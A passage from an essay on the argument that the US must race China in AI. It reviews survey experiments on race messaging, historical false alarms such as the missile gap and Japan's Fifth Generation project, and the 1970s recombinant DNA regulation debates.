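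Another reason for caution about this result is that the war message and the common-humanity message contained the same warning word for word and differed only in the quotation that followed. Musk's prediction of a world war may have produced the result, Hawking's more hopeful remark may have cancelled the warning's effect, or the difference may have been partly luck. The researchers tested three messages on two policies, six comparisons in all. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would appear statistically significant by the usual test.

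The most useful result may be that support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05 overall). If people had seen the two as alternatives, those who supported one would have tended to oppose the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. Even after reading about an arms race, these Americans didn't see a choice between competing and holding back, which is how the race argument usually presents the issue. Change Research found something similar in 2025, when majorities supported both strict rules and an American lead.

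The experiment is a weak test of the race argument because all the participants were exposed to some version of it. The control group also read that an arms race was beginning, and everyone read that the purpose of the investment was to avoid falling behind China. The nationalist message could only add to this. It may have failed because the argument doesn't persuade people, or because the argument had already had its full effect. The study also took place more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable AI system.

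### What have researchers tested since?

A search for randomised tests of the race argument from 2025 and 2026 found none, though some may exist. Two experiments from 2026 studied related questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in the United States, China and five other countries, in which people judged hypothetical regulations with varying features. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, including for AI in warfare. Citizens of all seven countries put safety first. People who make the race argument assume that the other side will not accept limits. The result for China bears on that assumption, but citizens' preferences are weak evidence of what their government would do.

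In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told some participants that an AI model came from the United States and others that it came from China, then had them discuss a controversial topic with it. The model was about equally persuasive in both cases. The experiment concerned how a model's stated origin affects trust in it, so it does not show whether the thought of Chinese competition changes people's views on regulation.

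Research on messages about AI and the environment is a better guide to how large an effect one might expect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist and described AI as either saving energy or consuming enormous amounts of it.

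On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable texts raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points, and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 29. Views on regulating AI companies moved only about a fifth as far. The unfavourable texts raised support for environmental regulation by 5.4 points. The favourable ones lowered it by 4.2, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. Of the favourable texts, only the one from a journalist had a significant effect, lowering support by 6 points. The economists write in their abstract that favourable messages reduced support for regulation, which is a stronger claim than their results justify. Average support in the control group was about 42, so typical readers still supported regulation after reading a favourable text.

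The favourable texts had a much larger effect on support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, which rose by 15 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the texts described energy savings in buildings, which is what the subsidies were for. If the race argument works in the same way, it should be most effective for policies that are plainly about China, such as banning chip exports, and less effective against a state law on hiring software, where people have to accept several further claims before China seems relevant. The 63 percent support for export bans in 2024 fits this idea, though that poll did not test it.

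The comparison is limited because few people have strong feelings about AI in heating systems, whereas many have strong feelings about China and hear about it from politicians they trust. That could make the race argument more persuasive than a message about energy, or it could mean most people have already made up their minds.

Researchers could test whether the race argument changes public support for AI laws with a fairly simple experiment. One group would read about a proposed AI law with no mention of China. A second would read the same text plus the claim that the law would help China win. A third would also read a rebuttal, since voters in a real campaign hear both sides. The researchers would measure support for the law immediately and again some weeks later. They would need about 1,600 people per group for a good chance of detecting a five-point change. The 2018 experiment had about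 500 per group, so it could reliably detect only changes of about nine points or more in the share who agreed.

### Does public opinion matter if officials are the audience?

The people who use the race argument in Washington may not need the public to believe it. The executive branch made some of the most important decisions justified by competition with China, such as the chip controls of October 2022, without a vote in Congress. None of the surveys and experiments described here sampled legislators, their staff or agency officials. The argument might persuade a senator who receives classified briefings, has donors in the industry and fears blame if China gets ahead, even if it doesn't persuade the public.

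Low public interest gives officials even more freedom. Most voters may prefer strict rules to an American lead, but very few choose a candidate on that basis, so a politician who disagrees with them risks little. Voters have more influence when an AI policy affects something they already care about. For example, the proposed ban on state AI laws failed despite the race argument after opponents focused the debate on protecting children and musicians.

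Public opinion also limits what politicians can safely claim. A White House official who took RAND's 72 percent as support for removing safety rules would probably be wrong, because most people chose safety in the polls that offered a choice. Campaigners for strict rules could make the opposite mistake and assume that voters don't care about China. Both would do better to look for policies that don't force people to choose between safety and competing with China, such as strict domestic testing combined with export controls, since many Americans appear to want both.

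These opinions may not last. A third of Americans told Pew they didn't know which country was ahead, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which found concern about AI in both parties, described the public as "waiting to see what politicians will do". People without firm views often take their lead from politicians they support. The 20-point gap between Republicans and Democrats over American leadership may be a sign that this has begun, since Trump has made winning the race a theme of his presidency. It could also reflect older differences between the parties over national power, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which. There would be better evidence that the race argument is changing what voters want if the gap widened and Republican support for strict rules fell while Republican leaders kept repeating the argument.

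## What happened when earlier technology races were declared?

Many Americans aren't sure who is ahead in AI, and in earlier technology races governments sometimes knew little more about their rivals, even with intelligence from spies. In 1939, American leaders heard that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. In the late 1950s, they heard that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles, and in 1983 that Japan would build the first intelligent computers. Each rival achieved much less than people feared. American analysts made the opposite mistake in the 1940s, when they expected the Soviet Union to build its first atomic bomb years later than it did.

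In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that leading experts raced against both the German bomb and Soviet missiles when they didn't need to, and that some of them later regretted it. They want governments to gather better intelligence rather than relax, and to avoid what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a military build-up badly matched to the dangers a state faces.

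### The German bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared this would lead to a bomb. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. They called such a bomb conceivable but not certain. They also gave two signs of German interest: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German foreign ministry official, worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

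These were only hints, but the German army did start a uranium project that year. Szilard had little to gain from exaggerating. The government's first grant, for materials that he and Enrico Fermi needed for their experiments, was $6,000.

The American effort grew slowly until the army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. By 1944 it was using 0.4 percent of the country's gross domestic product. Belfield and Ruhl write that Hitler had decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials.

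The Allies did not learn this for more than two years. A mission of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, followed their armies across Europe to look for German nuclear research. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where von Weizsäcker had been teaching. The mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers von Weizsäcker had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. The papers were the best evidence against the alarm that von Weizsäcker's job had helped to raise in 1939. In April 1945 the mission found the last German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's reactor in Chicago had done in 1942.

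The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Few people knew what Alsos had found, and Germany was no longer the expected target. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project would cost about two billion dollars, and its leaders would have had to explain the expense to Congress if it produced nothing. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone at the Los Alamos laboratory could see that the project's original reason had gone, but they kept working towards the first test that July.

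Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay he recalled that many others stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Nobody else recorded that remark, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

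Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to hurry in 1942, given what they knew. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so dangerous that even a small chance of one justified a large effort. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, but said the danger from Germany had partly justified it. After Strasbourg, the case for continuing was much weaker and rested on Japan and the Soviet Union, which the letter had not mentioned.

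Belfield and Ruhl also suggest that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons. Without the American project, Soviet spies would have had no secrets to steal. A delay is plausible, but physicists in several countries understood the basic idea by 1940, so someone would probably have built a bomb eventually.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

After the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and American analysts had to predict how long this would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts. In October 1946 they expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on dates that were more precise but proved less accurate, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first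 atomic bomb.

The analysts knew little about Soviet laboratories, so they based their predictions on what the Soviet Union lacked. The United States and Britain had bought up the best foreign sources of uranium and restricted exports of useful equipment. Rich ore was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent. The analysts concluded that this shortage would hold Soviet scientists back, whatever help they got from spies or captured Germans. But the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946.

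The analysts had better evidence available. In January 1947 a source in the East German town of Bitterfeld reported that a chemical plant there was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, and later reports traced shipments to a Soviet uranium plant. Chemists can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of it a year. With that much calcium, the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts discounted this evidence because it did not fit their figures for Soviet ore, which came from prewar geological surveys.

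They also based their estimates of the Soviet timetable on the Manhattan Project, although Soviet scientists had advantages the Americans had lacked. The Soviet scientists knew a bomb would work, could read the official American account published in 1945, and had stolen designs. They had also learned from American secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear fission, took this as a sign of secret work, and wrote to warn Stalin.

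Steury thinks the analysts should also have taken German expertise more seriously. He adds that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but the reactor Heisenberg's team had worked on at Haigerloch is strong evidence against this.

Steury gives no sign that anyone distorted the forecasts for political reasons, although predicting that a Soviet bomb was years away suited a government that was holding down defence spending. He suggests that analysts with scientific training trusted geological data more than reports from secret sources, and that they had too little time for the subject. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

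American policy changed quickly after the Soviet test became known. The White House announced it on 23 September, and in January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The CIA reorganised its analysts before the end of that year. Even so, the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, was another surprise, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. It came nine months after the American one.

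### The missile gap

Within a few years American analysts were making the opposite mistake and overestimating Soviet strength, beginning with bombers. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of a new long-range bomber, the Bison, and the US Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. The following year American intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

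The journalist Fred Kaplan describes how CIA economists discredited this forecast, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period. The economists studied photographs of the tail numbers on Bison bombers leaving the factory and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory built the planes in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, and that output was about half the official figure.

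The agencies dropped the large bomber forecasts in 1957 but still believed that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to destroy America's. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts essentially replaced "bombers" with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and kept the number 500. The Soviet Union had given them a reason when it tested an ICBM that August and launched the satellite Sputnik in October.

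In November 1957 an expert committee chaired by H. Rowan Gaither gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report on defence against a nuclear attack. Its members warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground as early as 1959, and asked for tens of billions of dollars in extra spending. The *Washington Post* soon published the gist. In December the intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. In the estimate itself, *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957), the agencies described 500 as an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force. They had not derived it from a count of missiles or factories.

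The United States then planned to have 24 ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that comparing these figures with the Soviet forecasts was misleading, because the forecasts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, while the American figures were how many Washington intended to build. The columnist Joseph Alsop went well beyond the official forecasts, telling readers in August 1958 to expect 1,000 Soviet ICBMs in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963.

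The agencies switched in early 1960 to forecasting what the Soviet Union would probably do. Their numbers fell, but they were still far too high. The CIA collection compares them with a later count of Soviet launchers:

| Date | Launchers, by later count | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
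| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force's figure for that date was within the range the other agencies accepted, and its officers predicted far more than everyone else only for later years.

Nobody had found a missile base to support these numbers. In the spring of 1960, analysts from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that a large missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and argued that so much activity should have left signs. The Air Force correctly replied that American spy planes had not yet photographed most of the Soviet Union. The flights ended in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down one of the planes.

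The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

The agencies finally got an answer from satellites. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. By September 1961 the agencies had enough evidence to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), now published by the Office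 of the Historian.

Belfield and Ruhl quote a slightly different version from Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who remembered the estimate as exactly four Soviet missiles against about 40 American ones. The figure of four matches the later count rather than the estimate, but the United States had more missiles in both versions.

The Soviet threat to Europe, by contrast, was real. In the same document, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within reach of NATO countries. The agencies had been right about these missiles all along, but American politicians were arguing about a different kind, which the Soviets had not built in large numbers.

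### Error, interest and votes

Much of the overestimate was an honest mistake. The first Soviet ICBM did well in tests, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy it widely. They did not know that it was a poor weapon. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. In September 1961 the analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller, more practical model. Without photographs of most of the country, nobody in Washington could have known this at the time.

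The interests of the armed services help to explain why their forecasts differed. The Air Force owned America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force would justify a larger Air Force budget. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and consistently predicted a smaller threat. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the forecasts that each had made in 1960 for the middle of the following year, which can be set beside their later ones:

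| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, for mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Agreed with joint figure | About 50 |

The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, even though they had as much to gain from a low number as the Air Force had from a high one. The Air Force's interest doesn't prove that its officers were lying, but their slowness to lower their estimate is more suspicious. They still believed there were about 50 launchers when satellite pictures had persuaded everyone else that there were 25 at most.

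Eisenhower's opponents used the missile gap against him. In January 1960 his new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Democratic senators suspected a trick. Lyndon Johnson, who was about to run for president, called in the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. The senators had some reason for doubt, since a year earlier Gates's predecessor had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

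John F. Kennedy, the Democratic nominee, said on television in October 1960 that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. This was in line with official intelligence, as the CIA was then forecasting 150 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, several times as many as the United States would have. The Arms Control Association accepts that intelligence officials had given Kennedy estimates that they later lowered. It also cites a historian's judgement that he preferred the Air Force's figures to what he heard from the Eisenhower administration. Kennedy did not invent the missile gap, but he can fairly be blamed for stating a disputed forecast as fact.

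The correction had less effect on policy than the scare. Sputnik had prompted the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and Kennedy expanded the missile force further after taking office. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and hundreds of other missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union was also expanding its arsenal fast. In 1962 Khrushchev had sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians explain partly as an attempt to offset the Soviet shortage of ICBMs.

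Kennedy wanted to know how the mistake had happened, so in 1963 he asked for a study of the missile gap. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a recording in which he said it was "bound to be of historic interest".

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. Officials called it the fifth generation because it would follow machines based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The new computers would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners hoped people could talk to the computers in ordinary language and use them to translate documents and get expert advice.

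In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth and that Japan had a plan to control it, while America had none. They warned that the United States might decline into an agrarian country. Their evidence was mainly the plan itself and Japan's record in other industries. Japanese companies had already taken much of the market for cars and televisions, and were overtaking American companies in memory chips.

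Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and he had helped to found companies that sold them. He therefore knew the subject well and also stood to gain from more spending on it. Other researchers and computer companies had similar reasons to welcome the alarm. Governments and companies replied with four large programmes:

| Programme | Money | What it produced |
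|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | About $400 million | Working parallel computers and trained researchers, but no successful product |
| MCC, US companies, from 1983 | Paid for by its members | Research on chips and software, and a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge |
| Strategic Computing, US Department of Defense, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Progress in parallel computing and speech recognition, but not the intelligent machines it promised |
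| Alvey, Britain, 1983–1988 | About £350 million | Closer ties between universities and companies, but little commercial gain |
| ESPRIT, European Community, from 1984 | About 1.5 billion ecus in its first phase | Cross-border research and common standards, while European computer makers lost ground |

(The ecu was the European Community's accounting currency, a forerunner of the euro.)

Japan's project failed mainly because its planners chose specialised machines while ordinary chips were improving quickly. By the time the specialised computers worked, cheaper general-purpose ones could do most of the same jobs. Expert systems were also hard to maintain, because someone had to write and update thousands of rules. In 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

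Japan really was a strong competitor in electronics, and several of the programmes launched in reply paid for useful research. Yet Feigenbaum and McCorduck had treated an ambitious plan as a forecast, as Eric Schmidt later did with China's 2017 AI plan. Governments that copied Japan's priorities also copied some of its mistakes, and little of the money went to neural networks, the approach behind today's AI models.

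Policy changed because results were disappointing, not because of any official finding that the race had been imaginary. The Pentagon cut spending on AI in the late 1980s. A 1984 law that made it easier for competing American companies to do research together without breaking competition rules remained in place after the alarm that had helped to pass it faded. In Britain, the Alvey programme did not save ICL, the country's main computer maker, and in 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of it without needing a fifth-generation computer to do so.

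### What can these cases teach about AI?

These cases can't show how often warnings of a race are wrong, because Belfield and Ruhl chose two famous false alarms. The Soviet bomb, which they left out, was a real threat. Sputnik was also a real Soviet success, although it was then taken as evidence of a missile lead that didn't exist. Someone who expects every warning to be false could miss a real one.

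In 2022 the two authors dismissed warnings of an "AI gap" with China because the United States and its allies dominated chips, the best research and the supply of talent. They were right that America led, and they warned against complacency. But by 2026 Chinese models were only two to eight months behind. Anyone who had taken American control of chips as a guarantee of a long lead would have made the same mistake as the analysts who expected a uranium shortage to hold back the Soviet Union.

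That comparison is the most useful one for export controls. A shortage can slow a rival, and poor ore did make the Soviet project harder. But the analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet scientists would find no way around the shortage, and ignored reports that they had. To judge whether chip controls are working, American officials should therefore look for signs of Chinese output, such as new models and data centres, as well as count the chips China is known to have.

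Open-weight AI models are easier to check than Soviet missiles were. Nobody outside the Soviet government could count the weapons Khrushchev boasted about, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. The published evidence on Chinese models is therefore much better than anything Kennedy had on Soviet missiles. Companies can still inflate their test scores, but they can't bluff on Khrushchev's scale about a model they have released.

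Progress in military systems and secret projects is harder to verify. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that may be unachievable. Satellites settled the missile dispute because launch sites are recognisable from above. A picture of a data centre shows its size and roughly how much electricity it uses, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or recommending videos.

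Intentions are even harder to observe. The missile forecasts failed largely because analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. People who infer from China's good models that its government must be racing to AGI make a similar assumption. The Soviet case is also a warning to their critics, because the low number of missiles in 1961 was temporary. Soviet leaders were waiting for a better missile, and a decade later they had more ICBMs than the United States. China's current caution about AGI could also be temporary, or it could last.

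How much uncertainty a government should tolerate depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Underestimating the Soviet Union in 1949 embarrassed the CIA, but the United States still had far more bombs. Underestimating Germany in 1942 might have given Hitler a nuclear monopoly. People who expect the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage see AI as like the German case and can reasonably act on weaker evidence, while those who expect rivals to catch up within months see it as closer to the Soviet case. These cases don't settle which group is right, but they do show that the fear of a monopoly can lead to one, since the United States raced to build the bomb before Germany and ended the war as the only nuclear power.

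The Soviet test also bears on the hope of using a lead to make AI safe. Hatz describes a study of the early nuclear years by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that even the security at Los Alamos did not stop important ideas from leaking. Ord expects AI ideas to leak too, which would keep rival teams close behind and leave the leader little time for safety work at the end. He therefore rejects plans to postpone that work until powerful systems are nearly ready. His argument is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal to spend part of a two-year lead on safety, unless laboratories become much better at keeping secrets than the Manhattan Project was.

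Large programmes also gained new reasons to continue after the original one had gone. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had failed to build a bomb. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed even after Germany's surrender made clear what he had learned from the Strasbourg papers, that there was no German bomb to beat. The American missile force likewise kept growing after satellite pictures in 1961 showed no Soviet lead. AI companies would have even less reason to stop if China turned out not to be racing, because they also compete with each other for customers and investors. A government could still change course on such evidence, but only if its officials kept looking for it and told the people doing the work.

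## How did earlier technology debates pass from specialists to the public?

Officials and experts made most of the decisions in the races over bombs, missiles and computers, often in secret. The public had more influence on the disputes over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, nuclear weapons in the early 1980s and genetically modified food in the late 1990s. Specialists had discussed each of these subjects for years before the public took it up, and the question changed as the debate spread.

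### The scientists' letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One would have put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and dropped that experiment.

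Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the worry then spread among molecular biologists. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, during most of the dispute. At a safety conference in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the benefit of controlling cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that those who died could easily have no connection to the research.

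That June, Herbert Boyer told another meeting about an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different sources would stick together. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and they published their request.

The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he, Baltimore and nine other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but all of them observed the pause.

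The public was already worried about genetics, though for a different reason. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, shows that newspapers and politicians had been discussing human cloning and the redesign of people since the 1960s. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on the social effects of the new biology, and two Nobel laureates testified against it. In 1971 Watson told a congressional panel that cloning people was too important a matter to leave to scientists and doctors.

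The 1974 letter dealt with a much narrower subject, germs that might escape from a laboratory, but many readers connected it with the older fears. In 1975 the *New York Times* introduced recombinant DNA by recalling the idea of "armies of obedient slaves".

### What Asilomar left out

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg decided the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

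Most of the talks were technical. The scientists sorted experiments by their possible danger and matched each class to a level of protection. Some protection was physical, such as sealed rooms, but Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, also promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on a say. According to Fredrickson, the warning made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next day they agreed to resume most experiments under safeguards, with four or five votes against. An NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules a day later.

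*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how the organisers of the Asilomar conference kept military uses off the agenda. David Baltimore opened the meeting by calling the technique "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but then said the conference was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses. The organisers left this out, and Berg offered a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

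A treaty against biological weapons came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union, which had signed it, had already started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. When scientists met in 2025 to mark the anniversary of Asilomar, they made biological weapons one of their five themes, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

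The public was also missing from the Asilomar conference. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their research on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away. Nobody from the group attended. Jonathan King, one of its members, thought that inviting a single left-wing critic to a meeting of 150 people would have been a set-up. Botelho notes that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as a case of insular self-regulation.

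That criticism is fair, but the narrow agenda also helped the meeting succeed. Biologists could agree on laboratory safety in four days because they shared a vocabulary and wanted to get back to work. They would have been unlikely to agree on weapons or human cloning in that time. The drawback was that people with other concerns had to raise them elsewhere.

### A city council and a dozen bills

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier permitted experiments. Some of its biologists objected, and a local weekly newspaper reported the dispute. The city council called a public hearing for 23 June, which happened to be the day the NIH published its full guidelines.

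Mayor Alfred Vellucci presided over the first hearing, where high-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land". In *Hypothetical Risk*, MIT's film of the hearing, he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments in the two highest of the NIH's four safety classes, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt by three months.

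The council also asked for a review board. The city manager appointed a panel of citizens, and explained in a letter that August that he had rejected the idea of filling the board with supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens (text in City of Cambridge, 1976). The panel recommended letting the research continue under extra safeguards, and the council made the recommendations law in February 1977. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, and he then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous.

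The ordinance extended the NIH's standards to privately funded work. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearings with making Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. Clear local rules may have reassured investors, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway.

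Other towns and states considered their own rules, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest of these bills. It was mainly meant to override local rules with temporary federal ones, as supporters of pre-emption later wanted for AI. More ambitious bills soon replaced it. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission like those that regulated atomic energy.

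None of the bills became law. Some members of Congress wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists, and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) adds that two House chairmen disliked each other, which helped kill Kennedy's proposal in committee. Scientists also lobbied hard. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how he later campaigned against any legislation and regretted supporting the pause.

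The NIH guidelines therefore remained the main national rules. Scientists who broke them risked losing their grants. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because the NIH could revise them quickly as knowledge improved. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency funding most of the research should not also police it.

### Did evidence or competition end the debate?

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, particularly for experiments with *E. coli*. Many scientists say it did so because the danger had turned out to be small. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut infection. No experiment had harmed anyone. A National Academies report from the following decade also says that early fears eased with experience.

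Susan Wright, a historian of science, rejects this explanation in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016). She argues that social interests settled the matter while the technical problems remained unresolved. The interests she lists include national governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists. Competition gave them a reason to loosen the rules, because companies and researchers could leave a country that was stricter than its neighbours. Thomas Maniatis moved his work from Harvard to a laboratory in New York State, and Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first laboratory in Geneva.

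If evidence alone had mattered, the NIH should have relaxed the rules only for K-12, the weakened strain that scientists had studied. The 1979 revision roughly fits this. In the early 1980s, however, the NIH relaxed its rules much more widely than findings about one strain could justify. Wright's account fits this later stage better.

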